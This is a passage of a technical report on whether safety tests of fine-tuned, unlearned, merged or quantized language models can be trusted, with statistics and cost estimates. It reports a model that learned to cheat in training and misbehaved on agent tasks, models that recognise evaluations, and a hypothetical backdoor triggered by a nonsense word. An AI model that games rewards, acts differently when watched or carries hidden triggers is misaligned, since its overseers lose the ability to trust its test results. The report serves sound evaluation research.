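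Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that hazardous knowledge did not return when they applied RMU and then quantized the model to 4 bits. Pruning, however, could bring it back. After gradient-difference unlearning, the model answered 26% of the hazard questions correctly. Pruning 45% of its weights with Wanda raised this to 46%, close to the 50% the original model scored after the same pruning. With another pruning method, SparseGPT, the score was only 28%.

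Even correcting unrelated facts could have this effect. When the researchers used LoRA to edit general-knowledge facts into the model unlearned with gradient difference, its score on the hazard questions rose from 26% to 54%, almost back to the original 58%. This result contradicts the claim in the paper's main text that editing does not disrupt this kind of unlearning. The same edits left the score at 29% in the model unlearned with RMU.

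### Suppressed or removed?

Harmless training can bring knowledge back if unlearning has only hidden it. Suppose a model gives a forbidden answer whenever a score is above zero. Its knowledge contributes 5 to the score, and unlearning adds a suppressing effect of −6, so the total is −1. If later training on something else weakens the suppression to −4, the total becomes 1 and the answer returns, even though the new data didn't include it. If unlearning had instead reduced the 5 to zero, later training would have no hidden knowledge to uncover.

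*Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes this kind of suppression in language models, where some neurons learn to keep the model from showing the target knowledge without removing it. Like further training, quantization could expose that knowledge, because rounding the weights could erase the small changes that block it.

A model may relearn a forgotten subject even if the new training data leaves that subject out. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that sentences structured like the forgotten text mattered more than data on a related topic, which earlier researchers had mostly blamed. Training on such sentences pushes the weights in much the same direction as training on the forgotten text would.

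To distinguish suppression from removal, researchers need to compare the unlearned model with one that never learned the material. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) describes a 2025 study of vision models that made this comparison. In most of the unlearned models, further training on only the retained data restored the forgotten material, but a model retrained without that material stayed robust. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) builds a similar comparison into a benchmark by teaching both kinds of model the same material. If the unlearned model recovers the material faster than the other model learns it, the unlearned model probably still had some of the knowledge.

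Suppression can also vary in degree. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), a network trained on an artificial grammar needed more steps to relearn deleted rules the longer it had trained without them. The study was small and synthetic, so it is unclear how well the result applies to commercial models.

Testing an unlearned model's answers doesn't show whether the knowledge was removed or only suppressed, because the model would pass either way. The difference may appear only after someone compresses the model or trains it again. Fact edits seem to fail differently, since losing an edit rarely brought back the original answer in Wen and Zhang's experiments.

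### What merging dilutes

Merging combines several fine-tuned versions of a model into one without further training. In the simplest case, the developer averages two sets of weights:

W = W₀ + ½Δ₁ + ½Δ₂

W₀ is the shared starting point, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes from each round of fine-tuning. Merging halves each change, so a safeguard present in only one of the two versions is diluted even if nothing in the other version counteracts it.

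In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two safety-trained versions of the one-billion-weight Gemma 3 model. One sorted medical prompts into four levels of harm with 77% accuracy. The other refused 88% of adversarial harmful requests. Across four merging methods, the merged models still refused 81% to 85% of those requests, but their sorting accuracy fell to 12.9% or lower. A developer who tested only refusals would have missed the drop in sorting accuracy.

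The two sets of weight changes were almost at right angles, so they did not oppose each other. But the refusal changes were four to five times as large in each layer, after training on 262,000 examples compared with 9,000 for sorting. When the researchers cut the refusal training to 9,000 examples too, the model refused 77% of the requests before merging and between 29% and 69% after. Sorting accuracy still did not exceed 20%.

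The merged models may still recognise harm but no longer reply with one of the four labels, which would explain part of their low accuracy. The original Gemma model scored 0.3% on a task where guessing would score about 25%, presumably because it did not use the labels. Applying half of the sorting model's change without merging in anything else would show how much of the loss comes from dilution alone.

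Merging a safety-trained model with its base model also weakens the effect of that training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested this on models with 7 and 12 billion weights. The merged models' scores on a toxic-language test fell towards those of the base models, while their scores on hazardous knowledge barely changed.

### Which steps most need a fresh check?

Ranked by the strength of the evidence, from strongest to weakest:

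1. Further training of an unlearned model. Several teams have seen forgotten material return in language and vision models, and comparison with retrained models supports the explanation.
2. Quantizing an unlearned model to 4 bits. The losses can be very large and the rounding mechanism is well understood, but Abitante and colleagues found no such return with the same methods and texts.
3. Merging. Dilution follows from the arithmetic, but the experiments cover few models and do not show how much dilution a given safeguard can withstand.
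4. Pruning, quantizing or unlearning after a fact edit. The evidence comes mainly from Kolbeinsson and colleagues, whose results range from no loss to the loss of nearly every edit, depending on the methods.
5. Quantizing a safety-trained model after training. Studies disagree even about whether refusals become weaker or stronger.
6. Quantizing to 8 bits. Most of the unlearning tests found almost no change, so the case for a fresh check rests largely on Perplexity's model, where the failure reached the public.

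## How far can a safety test of a fine-tuned model be trusted?

A safety test can usually detect a large loss of safety but is much less reliable for small changes. Chance, the judge model, the choice of prompts and the test settings can each move a result by several percentage points, sometimes by dozens.

### Chance

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much safety test results vary when nothing important changes. They fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion weights and a Mistral model with seven billion on the Dolly and Alpaca instruction sets, and saved a copy, or checkpoint, after each of five passes through the data. They repeated every run with five random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices during training. Including a control in which the Llama model trained on its own answers, they had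 150 checkpoints.

The researchers tested the checkpoints on SORRY-Bench's 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, after four passes through Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled 73% of them with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. A developer who trained the model once would have seen only one result from that range.

Part of this variation comes from how models choose words. A model picks each word from a list of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 it takes the most probable word, so differences between the five runs come from training alone. At 0.7 it sometimes takes a less probable word. The 73% and 82% appear to come from tests at 0.7, where both training and random word choice cause variation.

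To isolate the variation caused by random sampling, Fraser and colleagues tested each model five times at a temperature of 0.7. Results generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. When asked to write something cruel about Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model scolded the user on one attempt and wrote racist abuse on another, with the same weights.

The Llama models were also more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0. But the ranges for the five seeds overlapped, so a researcher who tested only one model could have found the opposite. Temperature had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

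Setting the temperature to 0 may not make a test fully repeatable. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models flipped between refusing and complying at an average rate of 7.8% with temperature 0 and 19.4% with temperature 1. Testing each prompt only once misclassified 7.6% of prompts.

The finding that fine-tuning can weaken refusals still holds. In Fraser and colleagues' main experiment, harmfulness rose substantially for both models on both datasets. Chance matters more for claims that one recipe is a few points safer than another.

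Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, proposes a null test, which means running the test twice on the same model. Because the model hasn't changed, any gap between the two results shows how much the test varies by itself. Across 40 model versions, the two runs typically differed by about three points on 180 questions about self-interest. A three-point change after fine-tuning would therefore be weak evidence of drift on that test. Kaplan also recommends that a report of "no change" state how large a change the test could have missed.

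### Judges that misread the answers

Most studies use a judge model to assess answers because people cannot read thousands of them. Fine-tuning can change the answers in ways that lead the judge to misclassify them. For example, Llama Guard, the judge used by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, often labelled single-letter replies from a fine-tuned Qwen3 as unsafe. In another case, a Llama model trained on yes/no questions answered "FALSE" to a request for help destroying the evidence of a murder. Llama Guard labelled that answer unsafe too, although it gave no help.

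The remedy is to check whether the answers make sense before counting how many are harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues use perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, in their case GPT-2. For an answer of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that GPT-2 gives to token i after seeing the earlier ones. If every token had a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2; if each had a probability of one in a thousand, it would be 1,000. Across their checkpoints of the four-billion-weight Qwen3, measured harmfulness tended to rise with perplexity. A developer who sees both rise should read some of the answers before concluding that the model has become dangerous.

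A perplexity check would pass a fluent reply that ignores the request, and discarding nonsensical replies does not show whether the model is safe at the task it now performs. The researchers therefore also suggest rewriting harmful requests in the format of that task. For a multiple-choice model, the test would offer harmful and harmless options and record which one the model picks. They cite a 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which this kind of rewriting systematically got around refusals, so the format could reveal failures that open-ended questions miss.

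Even an accurate judge may measure the wrong thing. SORRY-Bench's judge assesses whether a model fulfilled a request, not whether the answer did harm. When asked for political insults, Fraser and colleagues' Llama model made a vague remark about the economy, while the Mistral model produced a string of obscenities. The judge counted both answers as fulfilment, but a separate toxicity tool scored them 0.04 and 0.90 out of 1, respectively.

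The two kinds of measure can move in opposite directions. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained their smallest Llama model on Alpaca, its share of harmful answers fell between the first and fifth passes, while its compliance with harmful requests rose overall.

The wording of a judge's instructions can also affect its verdicts. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that rewording a judge's safety policy without changing its meaning flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the judge's normal variation. Many of the flips were in clear-cut cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels and found that their accuracy fell to nearly chance on answers unlike those used to validate them, including answers from other models or produced under attack. Judges may be similarly inaccurate on a fine-tuned model's answers if its style has changed enough.

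### Do a judge's errors cancel out?

Kaplan argues that a judge need not be perfect to detect drift. If it makes the same errors before and after fine-tuning, the errors cancel when one result is subtracted from the other. This depends on the judge making those errors equally often for both models. Let h be the share of answers that are truly harmful, s the share of those that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

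sh + f(1 − h)

If fine-tuning changes s or f, the measured rate changes even when h does not.

Nikkumbh and colleagues tested this on their multilingual model, Tiny Aya. They registered their main hypotheses in advance and fine-tuned the model with three random seeds. On 291 harmful prompts, the share of Korean answers flagged by their judge, Qwen3Guard, rose by 12.7 percentage points after fine-tuning, averaged over the seeds. Native speakers then read Korean answers from one of the training runs without being told which version of the model had written them.

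| Who judged the answers | Rise in unsafe Korean answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 14.1 points |
| First outside reader | 6.0 points |
| Second outside reader | 10.4 points |
| Third outside reader | 9.6 points |

The outside readers found a rise about 40% to 75% as large as the judge's. One of the researchers had also read Korean answers and found no statistically clear rise.

That researcher's marks suggest why the errors did not cancel. In one set of answers, Qwen3Guard caught 4 of the 10 answers from the original model that the researcher considered unsafe, and 10 of the 13 from the fine-tuned model. It wrongly flagged 3 of 148 safe answers before fine-tuning and 9 of 135 after. With those error rates, a true rise from 6% to 9% would look like a rise from about 4% to 13%. The counts are small, and the researcher knew which result the team expected, but the example shows how a judge's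 errors can make a real change look three times as large.

Nikkumbh and colleagues also ran the judge on answers to harmless prompts, where it should have found little to flag. After fine-tuning, the share of Korean answers it flagged rose by 5.5 percentage points. If that whole increase was error, the average rise on harmful prompts shrinks from 12.7 points to 7.2. This correction is rough because the harmless prompts were written to sound dangerous and nobody read the answers.

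The size of the weight change doesn't explain the result, because random weight changes in the control moved the flagged share of Korean answers by only 0.3 points. But the random changes also left the model's score on ordinary tasks intact, while fine-tuning lowered it from 6.32 to 5.94 on a seven-point scale. The control therefore can't rule out that clumsier writing triggered some of the flags.

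On a second model, IBM's Granite, the judge measured a rise of 21 points in Korean, but only two of four readers detected one. Nikkumbh and colleagues conclude that drift measured by a judge is a real signal that overstates the harm. They recommend scoring harmless prompts with the same judge and having a native speaker read a blinded sample before trusting the result.

### Choosing the prompts

Two tests of the same model can give very different results. One of Seth and colleagues' medical models, based on Llama 3.1, refused 79.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench. They treat this as a disagreement between benchmarks, but they used a judge model to assess the HarmBench answers and a program to check whether the AdvBench replies opened with a standard refusal phrase. The program would have counted a refusal worded any other way as compliance.

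Another of their medical models, based on Llama 3.2, refused 81.5% of AdvBench prompts and 57.5% of HarmBench prompts, so AdvBench is not simply the harder set. Scoring the first model's answers to both sets by both methods would show how much of its 57-point gap comes from the prompts.

A general test can also miss the harm that matters most to a particular business. Seth and colleagues' credit-risk model lost only four points on general harmful prompts, a drop many developers would accept, but nearly all of its answers to the discriminatory lending prompts became biased. If there were 24 lending prompts, the fall in refusals from 8.3% to zero could easily be chance, but such a large rise in biased answers would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.

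General safety tests consist mostly of obviously harmful requests, such as requests for malware or instructions for a crime. A lending model can do harm in an answer that looks like any other loan decision. A test can detect this only if its prompts resemble real applications and its scoring covers unlawful reasons for a decision.

The credit-risk case also shows a weakness in comparing a fine-tuned model only with the original. Two thirds of the original model's answers to the lending prompts were already biased. A lender that required only that fine-tuning make nothing worse could have approved a model that was unfit for lending from the start.

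Writing a safety test for one business is harder if the LLM judge does not apply that business's rules. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 judges and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety differed from what they already treated as safe. A lender would need to check the judge's verdicts against decisions made by people who know lending law.

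The result of a safety test can depend on the type of task as well as the topic. Kaplan describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat during training and then became more broadly misaligned. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look safe in chat tests, but it still misbehaved on agent tasks. A developer who deploys an agent therefore needs to test it on agent tasks.

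### Settings that hide a change

Many models can write out their reasoning before answering, and operators often shorten or disable this step to save time and money. Kaplan found that the reasoning step can hide almost all of the drift. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5, a model with nine billion weights, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of training answers that contained subtly harmful advice. Kaplan then measured how often the model declined to seek more resources or access than its task required, and how often it gave harmful advice on new medical questions.

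The changes in the table are in percentage points, relative to a model trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training data | Change in declining, reasoning on | Change in declining, reasoning off | Harmful advice, reasoning on | Harmful advice, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

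At a harmful share of 75%, a developer who tested the model with reasoning on would have found almost nothing wrong, but the same weights produced a drop of 30 points with reasoning off. A few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the drift. Meaningless filler in place of the reasoning also seemed to hide some of it, so the content of the reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

Kaplan used deliberately harmful data and only one reasoning model, so the result may not hold for harmless fine-tuning or much larger models. Still, testing with reasoning both on and off is a simple precaution. It follows the same principle as testing the compressed version that users will receive, which would have caught the refusals that returned in Perplexity's 8-bit model.

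### Models that recognise a test

A test would also mislead if a model behaved better whenever it recognised that it was being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They assembled 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where each record came from. The score is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

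The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three closed model families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest model scored highest. The models may also distinguish tests from deployment internally without being asked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activations of all six models studied.

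Li and colleagues measured whether models recognise a test, not whether they behave differently when they do. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that strengthening or weakening models' internal awareness of being tested changed their safety behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Other researchers added explicit statements about being tested to the reasoning of open-weight models, or removed them, and found at most a small effect on the models' answers.

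Kaplan found no less drift on the questions that looked most like tests than on the others. This is mildly reassuring for small models, but Kaplan also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of an advanced model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning offers some protection against distortion from the model recognising a test, because an effect that is equal in both versions cancels out. As with judge errors, this protection disappears if fine-tuning changes how readily the model recognises a test or how it responds when it does.

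### Can measurements inside the model replace tests?

Vishnubhotla and colleagues call for measures based on the model's internal activity because behavioural results depend so much on prompts, judges and settings. A common method is to run harmful prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and measure how far its activations extend along a direction associated with refusal. *RefusalGuard* treats a fall in this quantity as a sign that harmful prompts activate the refusal mechanism less strongly.

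Kaplan's experiment shows that internal readings can reveal a problem that one behavioural test missed, but not that they can reveal problems that a broader set of behavioural tests would miss. The readings for Qwen3.5 moved steadily as the share of harmful training data grew, while the model's answers with reasoning on barely changed. But Kaplan took the readings with reasoning off, and the model's answers to ordinary questions in that setting showed the same drift.

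Other internal measurements have failed to track behaviour. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) fine-tuned WildGuard, a model built to detect unsafe content, on harmless data. Afterwards, the model refused one of 20 harmful prompts, down from seven. But a score for how well it internally separated harmful from harmless content rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01. A test based only on that score would have missed the damage.

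Nikkumbh and colleagues found a different kind of mismatch, in which fine-tuning moved Korean and English prompts almost equally far along Tiny Aya's refusal direction, but the judge detected a rise in unsafe answers only in Korean. The internal measurement showed a change, but not in which language it would lead to more unsafe answers.

Edits allow a more exact internal check, because the developer knows which output the edited matrix should produce. After fine-tuning, the developer can find the new key, multiply it by the current matrix and compare the result with v∗. A large difference means the edit may have failed. A match is less conclusive, because later layers may no longer turn v∗ into the intended answer. Glass and colleagues found that the correction usually remained in the weights even when the edited behaviour had disappeared, so checking only that it is still there is less reliable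 still.

Internal checks also require access to the model's weights or activations. A business that fine-tunes a closed model through a provider's interface usually has neither, so it must rely on behavioural tests or on the provider's checks.

### Inputs nobody tried

Neither kind of measurement can prove that a model is free of failures. Suppose an attacker has planted an edit that makes a model comply with any request containing a certain nonsense word. If none of 10,000 test prompts contains the word, the model may refuse all of them. Its activations may look normal too, because they depend on the same prompts. Someone who inspects the weights directly doesn't need to guess the word, but does need to recognise the edit among billions of numbers.

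A safety test can miss failures even when no attacker has edited the model. The medical version of Llama 2 refused every plainly worded AdvBench request, but some automated attacks still succeeded against it, so its perfect score applied only to the prompts in the test.

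## How much testing is enough, and what does it cost?

Fifty harmful prompts are usually enough to detect a drop of 20 percentage points in a model's refusal rate, but detecting a five-point drop can take more than 400. Running that many prompts costs a few dollars per model. Having people read the answers costs far more, and testing models that work as agents can too.

### Detecting a fall in refusals

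Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, and its developer wants to know whether fine-tuning has lowered this to 90%. By convention, the test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and should detect a real fall of this size 80% of the time. If each model gets its own random sample of prompts, the number of prompts per model is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

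Here p₁ is 0.95, p₂ is 0.90 and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.842 from the 80% detection rate. The answer is 435.

| Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75% | 49 |
| 95% | 85% | 141 |
| 95% | 90% | 435 |
| 95% | 94% | 8,158 |
| 60% | 55% | 1,534 |

The last row shows that a five-point fall is harder to detect when the model initially refuses about half of the requests than when it refuses nearly all of them, because the results vary more.

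SORRY-Bench, with 440 requests, is about large enough to detect a five-point fall from 95%. Many tests are smaller. Kaplan used 35 harmful requests and calculated that they could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points. When Qwen3.5's refusal rate on that test fell from 87% to 79% after training on correct medical advice, the fall could have been due to chance. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of how safely agents use tools, had about 252 answers per condition and could detect differences of 10 to 13 points.

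The conventional settings may not suit a safety team, because a detection rate of 80% means missing one real fall in five. Raising the rate to 95% takes 719 prompts per model instead of 435. A firm that runs 600 tests a year should also expect about 30 false alarms even if none of its models has changed, so it needs a plan for flagged models, such as retesting them with fresh prompts.

### Giving both models the same prompts

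A developer can often manage with fewer prompts by giving the same ones to both models. If both refuse a prompt, or both comply, that prompt provides no evidence of a change in either direction. Only the prompts on which they differ do. Let b be the share that only the original refuses and c the share that only the fine-tuned model refuses. The fall in refusals is b − c, and the number of prompts needed is about

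n = 7.85 × (b + c − (b − c)²) / (b − c)²

In each row below, refusals fall from 95% to 90%.

| Only the original refuses | Only the fine-tuned model refuses | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 150 |
| 7% | 2% | 275 |
| 9.5% | 4.5% | 432 |

The last row is what we would expect if the two models' refusals were unrelated, and pairing gains almost nothing there. The first row is slightly optimistic, because 150 prompts would produce only seven or eight differences and the formula is an approximation.

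For such small counts, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses an exact version of McNemar's test, which treats each prompt where the models differ as a coin toss. Suppose the models differ on 25 prompts, and only the original refuses on 19 of them. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance 1.5% of the time. If the models differ on fewer than six prompts, no split can be significant at the 5% level.

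Kotawala (2026) calculated in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* that pairing typically cut the number of prompts needed by a factor of 2.15 for 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard. Those comparisons were of accuracy between different models. A fine-tuned model may agree with its parent more often, which would make the reduction larger. Kotawala also warns of a common mistake with standard sample-size calculators. Some report the unpaired sample size in a form that gives half the correct number after the usual correction for pairing. In one example, this mistake gave 515 prompts instead of 1,028.

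### Ruling out rare failures

A developer may care less about a fall in the average than about whether the model ever does something unacceptable. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 prompts produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. If one prompt fails, the bound rises to about 0.16%. Even 0.1% may be too high for a popular service, since a million harmful requests a month could produce 1,000 failures.

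The bound holds only for requests like those in the sample, so it does not cover an attacker who searches for an unusual prompt that works. The prompts must also be independent. Kaplan used six paraphrases of each question about self-interest but counted them as one unit because the answers are correlated. By that standard, 3,000 prompts made by rewording 30 questions are closer to 30 trials than to 3,000.

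A judge model's errors also weaken the bound. If the judge catches only half of the harmful answers, the bound doubles to 6/n. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes how to certify that a failure rate is below a chosen limit despite such errors. The method uses a small set of human-labelled answers to estimate how often the judge is wrong, then adjusts the pass mark for the larger set that only the judge has labelled.

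Testing a new prompt usually improves an estimate of an average more than sampling a second answer to an old one. Repeated sampling is useful when the result on a particular prompt matters. In *The Instability of Safety*, a single answer from Llama 3.1 matched the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, but 90.3% at temperature 1. With three answers, agreement at temperature 1 rose only to about 95%.

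### A model with 10,000 edits

A developer who has written 10,000 facts into a model and then fine-tuned it can estimate how many edits survived by testing a random sample. In GPT-J, LoRA fine-tuning reduced the efficacy of 10,000 MEMIT edits from above 96% to 67%. A sample of 100 edits would have put the surviving share between about 58% and 76%, which is precise enough to show that many edits had been lost.

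Testing a random sample of edits can't confirm that a particular edit works. If 300 edits chosen at random from the 10,000 all work, as many as 100 of the 10,000 may still have failed, and any particular edit had only a 3% chance of being tested. An edit that stops a medical assistant from recommending a dangerous dose therefore needs its own test, with several wordings of the question and repeated answers to each.

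For facts with short, known answers, testing only a sample of the edits may not be worth the trouble. If each question takes 50 tokens and each answer 10, testing all 10,000 edits would cost about $3 at the prices used below, and a program could check the answers without a judge. Even a full test with one question per edit would not cover reworded questions or unrelated facts. Sampling makes more sense for edits to image models. At 25 images per edit, a full test would produce 250,000 images, and He and colleagues needed people to label theirs.

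### What would it cost to test 50 models every month?

The estimate below is for a firm that maintains 50 fine-tuned models and updates each one monthly. It assumes prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which *Every Eval Ever* (2026) uses for a mid-tier commercial model. The other quantities are illustrative, and a firm should replace them with its own.

| Item | Assumptions | Monthly cost |
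|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000 prompts, 3 answers each, 50 models; 100 tokens in and 300 out per answer | $720 |
| Judge model | One call per answer; 700 tokens in and 50 out | $428 |
| Human review | 100 answers per model, 2 minutes each, $50 an hour | $8,333 |
| Total | | $9,481 |

That is about $190 per model each month, or $114,000 a year for all 50. Human review accounts for 88% of the cost. The estimate leaves out engineers' time and the work of writing prompts, which could be substantial for a specialised business. It also assumes the firm has saved the original models' answers for comparison.

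For the same total of 150,000 answers, the firm could collect one answer to each of 3,000 prompts instead of three to each of 1,000. That is enough for the 0.1% bound if all 3,000 prompts are independent requests that the model should refuse. The test would cost the same to run, but someone would have to find or write three times as many prompts.

The estimate covers one training run per model because the firm needs to test the weights it will ship. Differences between random seeds, such as the nine-point gap Fraser and colleagues found, matter more when a firm wants to approve a training recipe and stop testing each resulting model. Testing five runs of every model would raise the monthly cost to about $47,400, excluding training.

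A second round of tests with reasoning switched on would add about $5,600 a month if each answer needed another 2,000 tokens of reasoning. A more expensive model, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, would raise the original $1,148 for answers and judging to $1,913. Providers commonly give a 50% discount for requests that can wait, which would lower the original $1,148 to $574.

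Published costs suggest these amounts are plausible for tests with short answers. Li and colleagues estimated that repeating their study of test recognition would cost $9,011 at list prices, or $4,505 with the discount. They describe their actual cost, $2,627, as falling between these two figures, but it is lower than both. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) reports that a set of difficult science questions cost $81.27 to run on GPT-4.5 and $0.57 on a Llama model with 90 billion weights.

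Agent tests can cost much more than chat tests, because an agent may call the model hundreds of times to complete one task. Running all of *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) cost between $285 and $30,581 per model, so testing 50 models every month would cost between about $14,000 and $1.5 million a month. *AutoformBench* (2026), in which agents translate advanced mathematics into a form that a computer can check, cost $125,606 for 3,069 attempts, or about $41 each. These benchmarks measure ability, and a safety test could use shorter tasks, but a firm that deploys agents can't assume that its tests will cost as little as chat tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) notes that rising test costs already burden small academic groups.

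### Predicting the damage from the training data

A developer could save money by identifying risky training data before training. One option is to score each example by how likely it is to weaken refusals, as Wang and colleagues did. To check their scores, they divided the examples into five groups of 1,000, from highest to lowest risk, and trained a separate model on each.

In 10 of 12 settings, the share of harmful answers fell steadily from the riskiest group to the safest. With five rival methods, this happened in only two of 30 settings in total. The scores also carried over to larger models. When the groups were based on scores from the eight-billion-weight Qwen3, the 32-billion-weight version gave harmful answers to 29% of requests after training on the riskiest group and 2% after training on the safest.

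The ranking is good, but a developer cannot use it to predict how much safety a model will lose. With scores based on one of the two danger directions, the riskiest groups produced harmful-answer rates from 30% to 80%, depending on the model and dataset, so a developer would still have to test the result.

*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses activations instead. It finds the direction that separates compliant answers to harmful requests from refusals, then measures how much further each training answer lies along it than the model's own answer would. After training on the 1,000 Dolly examples that Llama Guard, an ordinary content filter, considered safest, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 67% of the requests in one test set. After training on the 1,000 examples that *DataShield*'s method ranked safest, it gave harmful answers to 2%.

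Filtering a realistic dataset worked less well. Zhang and colleagues removed the riskiest 20% of 10,000 examples and trained on the rest. The table shows the share of harmful answers from Llama 3 on the same test set.

| Training data | Before training | All examples | Riskiest 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 14.25% |
| Dolly | 12.75% | 79% | 60% |

The filter removed most of the damage on Alpaca but left most of it on Dolly. A developer who relied on the filter instead of running the safety test would have released a model that complied with more than half of the harmful requests. The comparison with other filters is uncertain because several Dolly results for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 match to two decimal places on all three test sets, probably because of a copying error.

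### Predicting it from the weights

The size of the weight change is easy to calculate but a poor guide to safety. Springer and colleagues describe earlier work in which changing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while changing a random 3% had almost no effect. Knowing which model a fine-tuned version started from is not enough to predict its safety either. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, audited public fine-tuned models with 12,538 prompts and found that safety scores for seven versions of a one-billion-weight Llama model ranged from six points above the original's to 14 points below.

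*SAFE-DRIFT* gives more weight to parameter changes in sensitive directions. It predicts drift as ΔθᵀFΔθ, where Δθ is the change in parameters and F is the Fisher information matrix for a set of reference prompts whose answers should stay the same. As the researchers varied how much drift they allowed, the predictions had a rank correlation with the measured changes of 0.967 in a medical setting and 0.670 in an emotional-support setting (1 is perfect).

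However, the measure was how much the model's answers changed, for better or worse. In the emotional-support setting, for example, fine-tuning improved performance on the reference task. The method can also underestimate drift if the reference prompts leave out a behaviour that matters. A lender that used only general harmful requests as its reference might get a reassuring prediction for a model that had become more discriminatory.

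### A quick screen before the full test

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, propose a screen that uses a model's activations from before the model writes anything, so testers don't need to collect answers or use a judge. They calculate a refusal direction from 11 harmful and 11 harmless prompts in a safety-trained reference model. They then measure how closely a related model's activations align with that direction on harmful prompts, including 11 disguised ones, and convert the result to a score from 0 to 100.

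On 18 models that were not used to calibrate it, the score correlated at 0.934 with the share of harmful requests that the models did not fulfil. Given two models, it correctly identified the safer one 83% of the time. Screening five models with the score was 3.2 to 80.5 times as fast as using the ordinary test.

Those times exclude the behavioural tests needed for calibration. For Llama, a full test took about 572 seconds per model, while the screen took about 90 seconds per model after a one-time setup of 455 seconds. If calibration required full tests on seven models, the screen would save time only from the tenth model onwards. A firm with 50 models built on the same base would pass that point in the first month.

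The screen's errors are a bigger concern. It scored one Llama variant as much safer than it was. Among the calibration models, a Gemma variant aligned less closely with the refusal direction than the original did, yet it fulfilled only 8% of harmful requests, while the original fulfilled 23%. A strong correlation across models that range from cautious to uncensored is also weak evidence that the screen can detect a five-point fall.

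Any screen that decides which models get the full test will miss some damaged models. If the screen and the full test each catch 80% of damaged models, and their errors are independent, using them in sequence catches only 64%. In the estimate above, a screen that cleared 40 of the 50 models would save about $900 a month in generating and judging answers, and about $6,700 in human review. The firm could keep most of that saving by running the automated test on every model and having people read answers only from the models it flags.

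Checking that the new model does its job well is not enough to show that it is safe. When Nikkumbh and colleagues trained their multilingual model to summarise news, it became better at summarising, but the share of its Korean answers to harmful prompts that the judge flagged rose by 4.5 points.

### Should a small change get a small test?

Even a brief round of fine-tuning may need more than a brief check, because small, harmless changes have caused large losses. Springer and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instructions made refusals drop sharply within five training steps. Guo and colleagues needed only a hundred harmless examples to undo most of a model's refusals.

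This is a decisive objection to skipping the test after a small change. It is a weaker objection to using a small test, because large samples are needed only to detect small losses. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, one guard model's refusal rate fell from 85% to zero after fine-tuning on harmless data, and 20 prompts were more than enough to show it.

A small test can still miss a large loss if it looks in the wrong place, as when refusals weaken only in Korean or only with reasoning switched off. The minimum test should therefore cover every language and setting in which people will use the model, even if it has few prompts for each. A graded rule might look like this:

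| When | What to test |
|---|---|
| After any change to the weights or how they are stored | Every critical edit, and about 50 harmful prompts in each language and setting |
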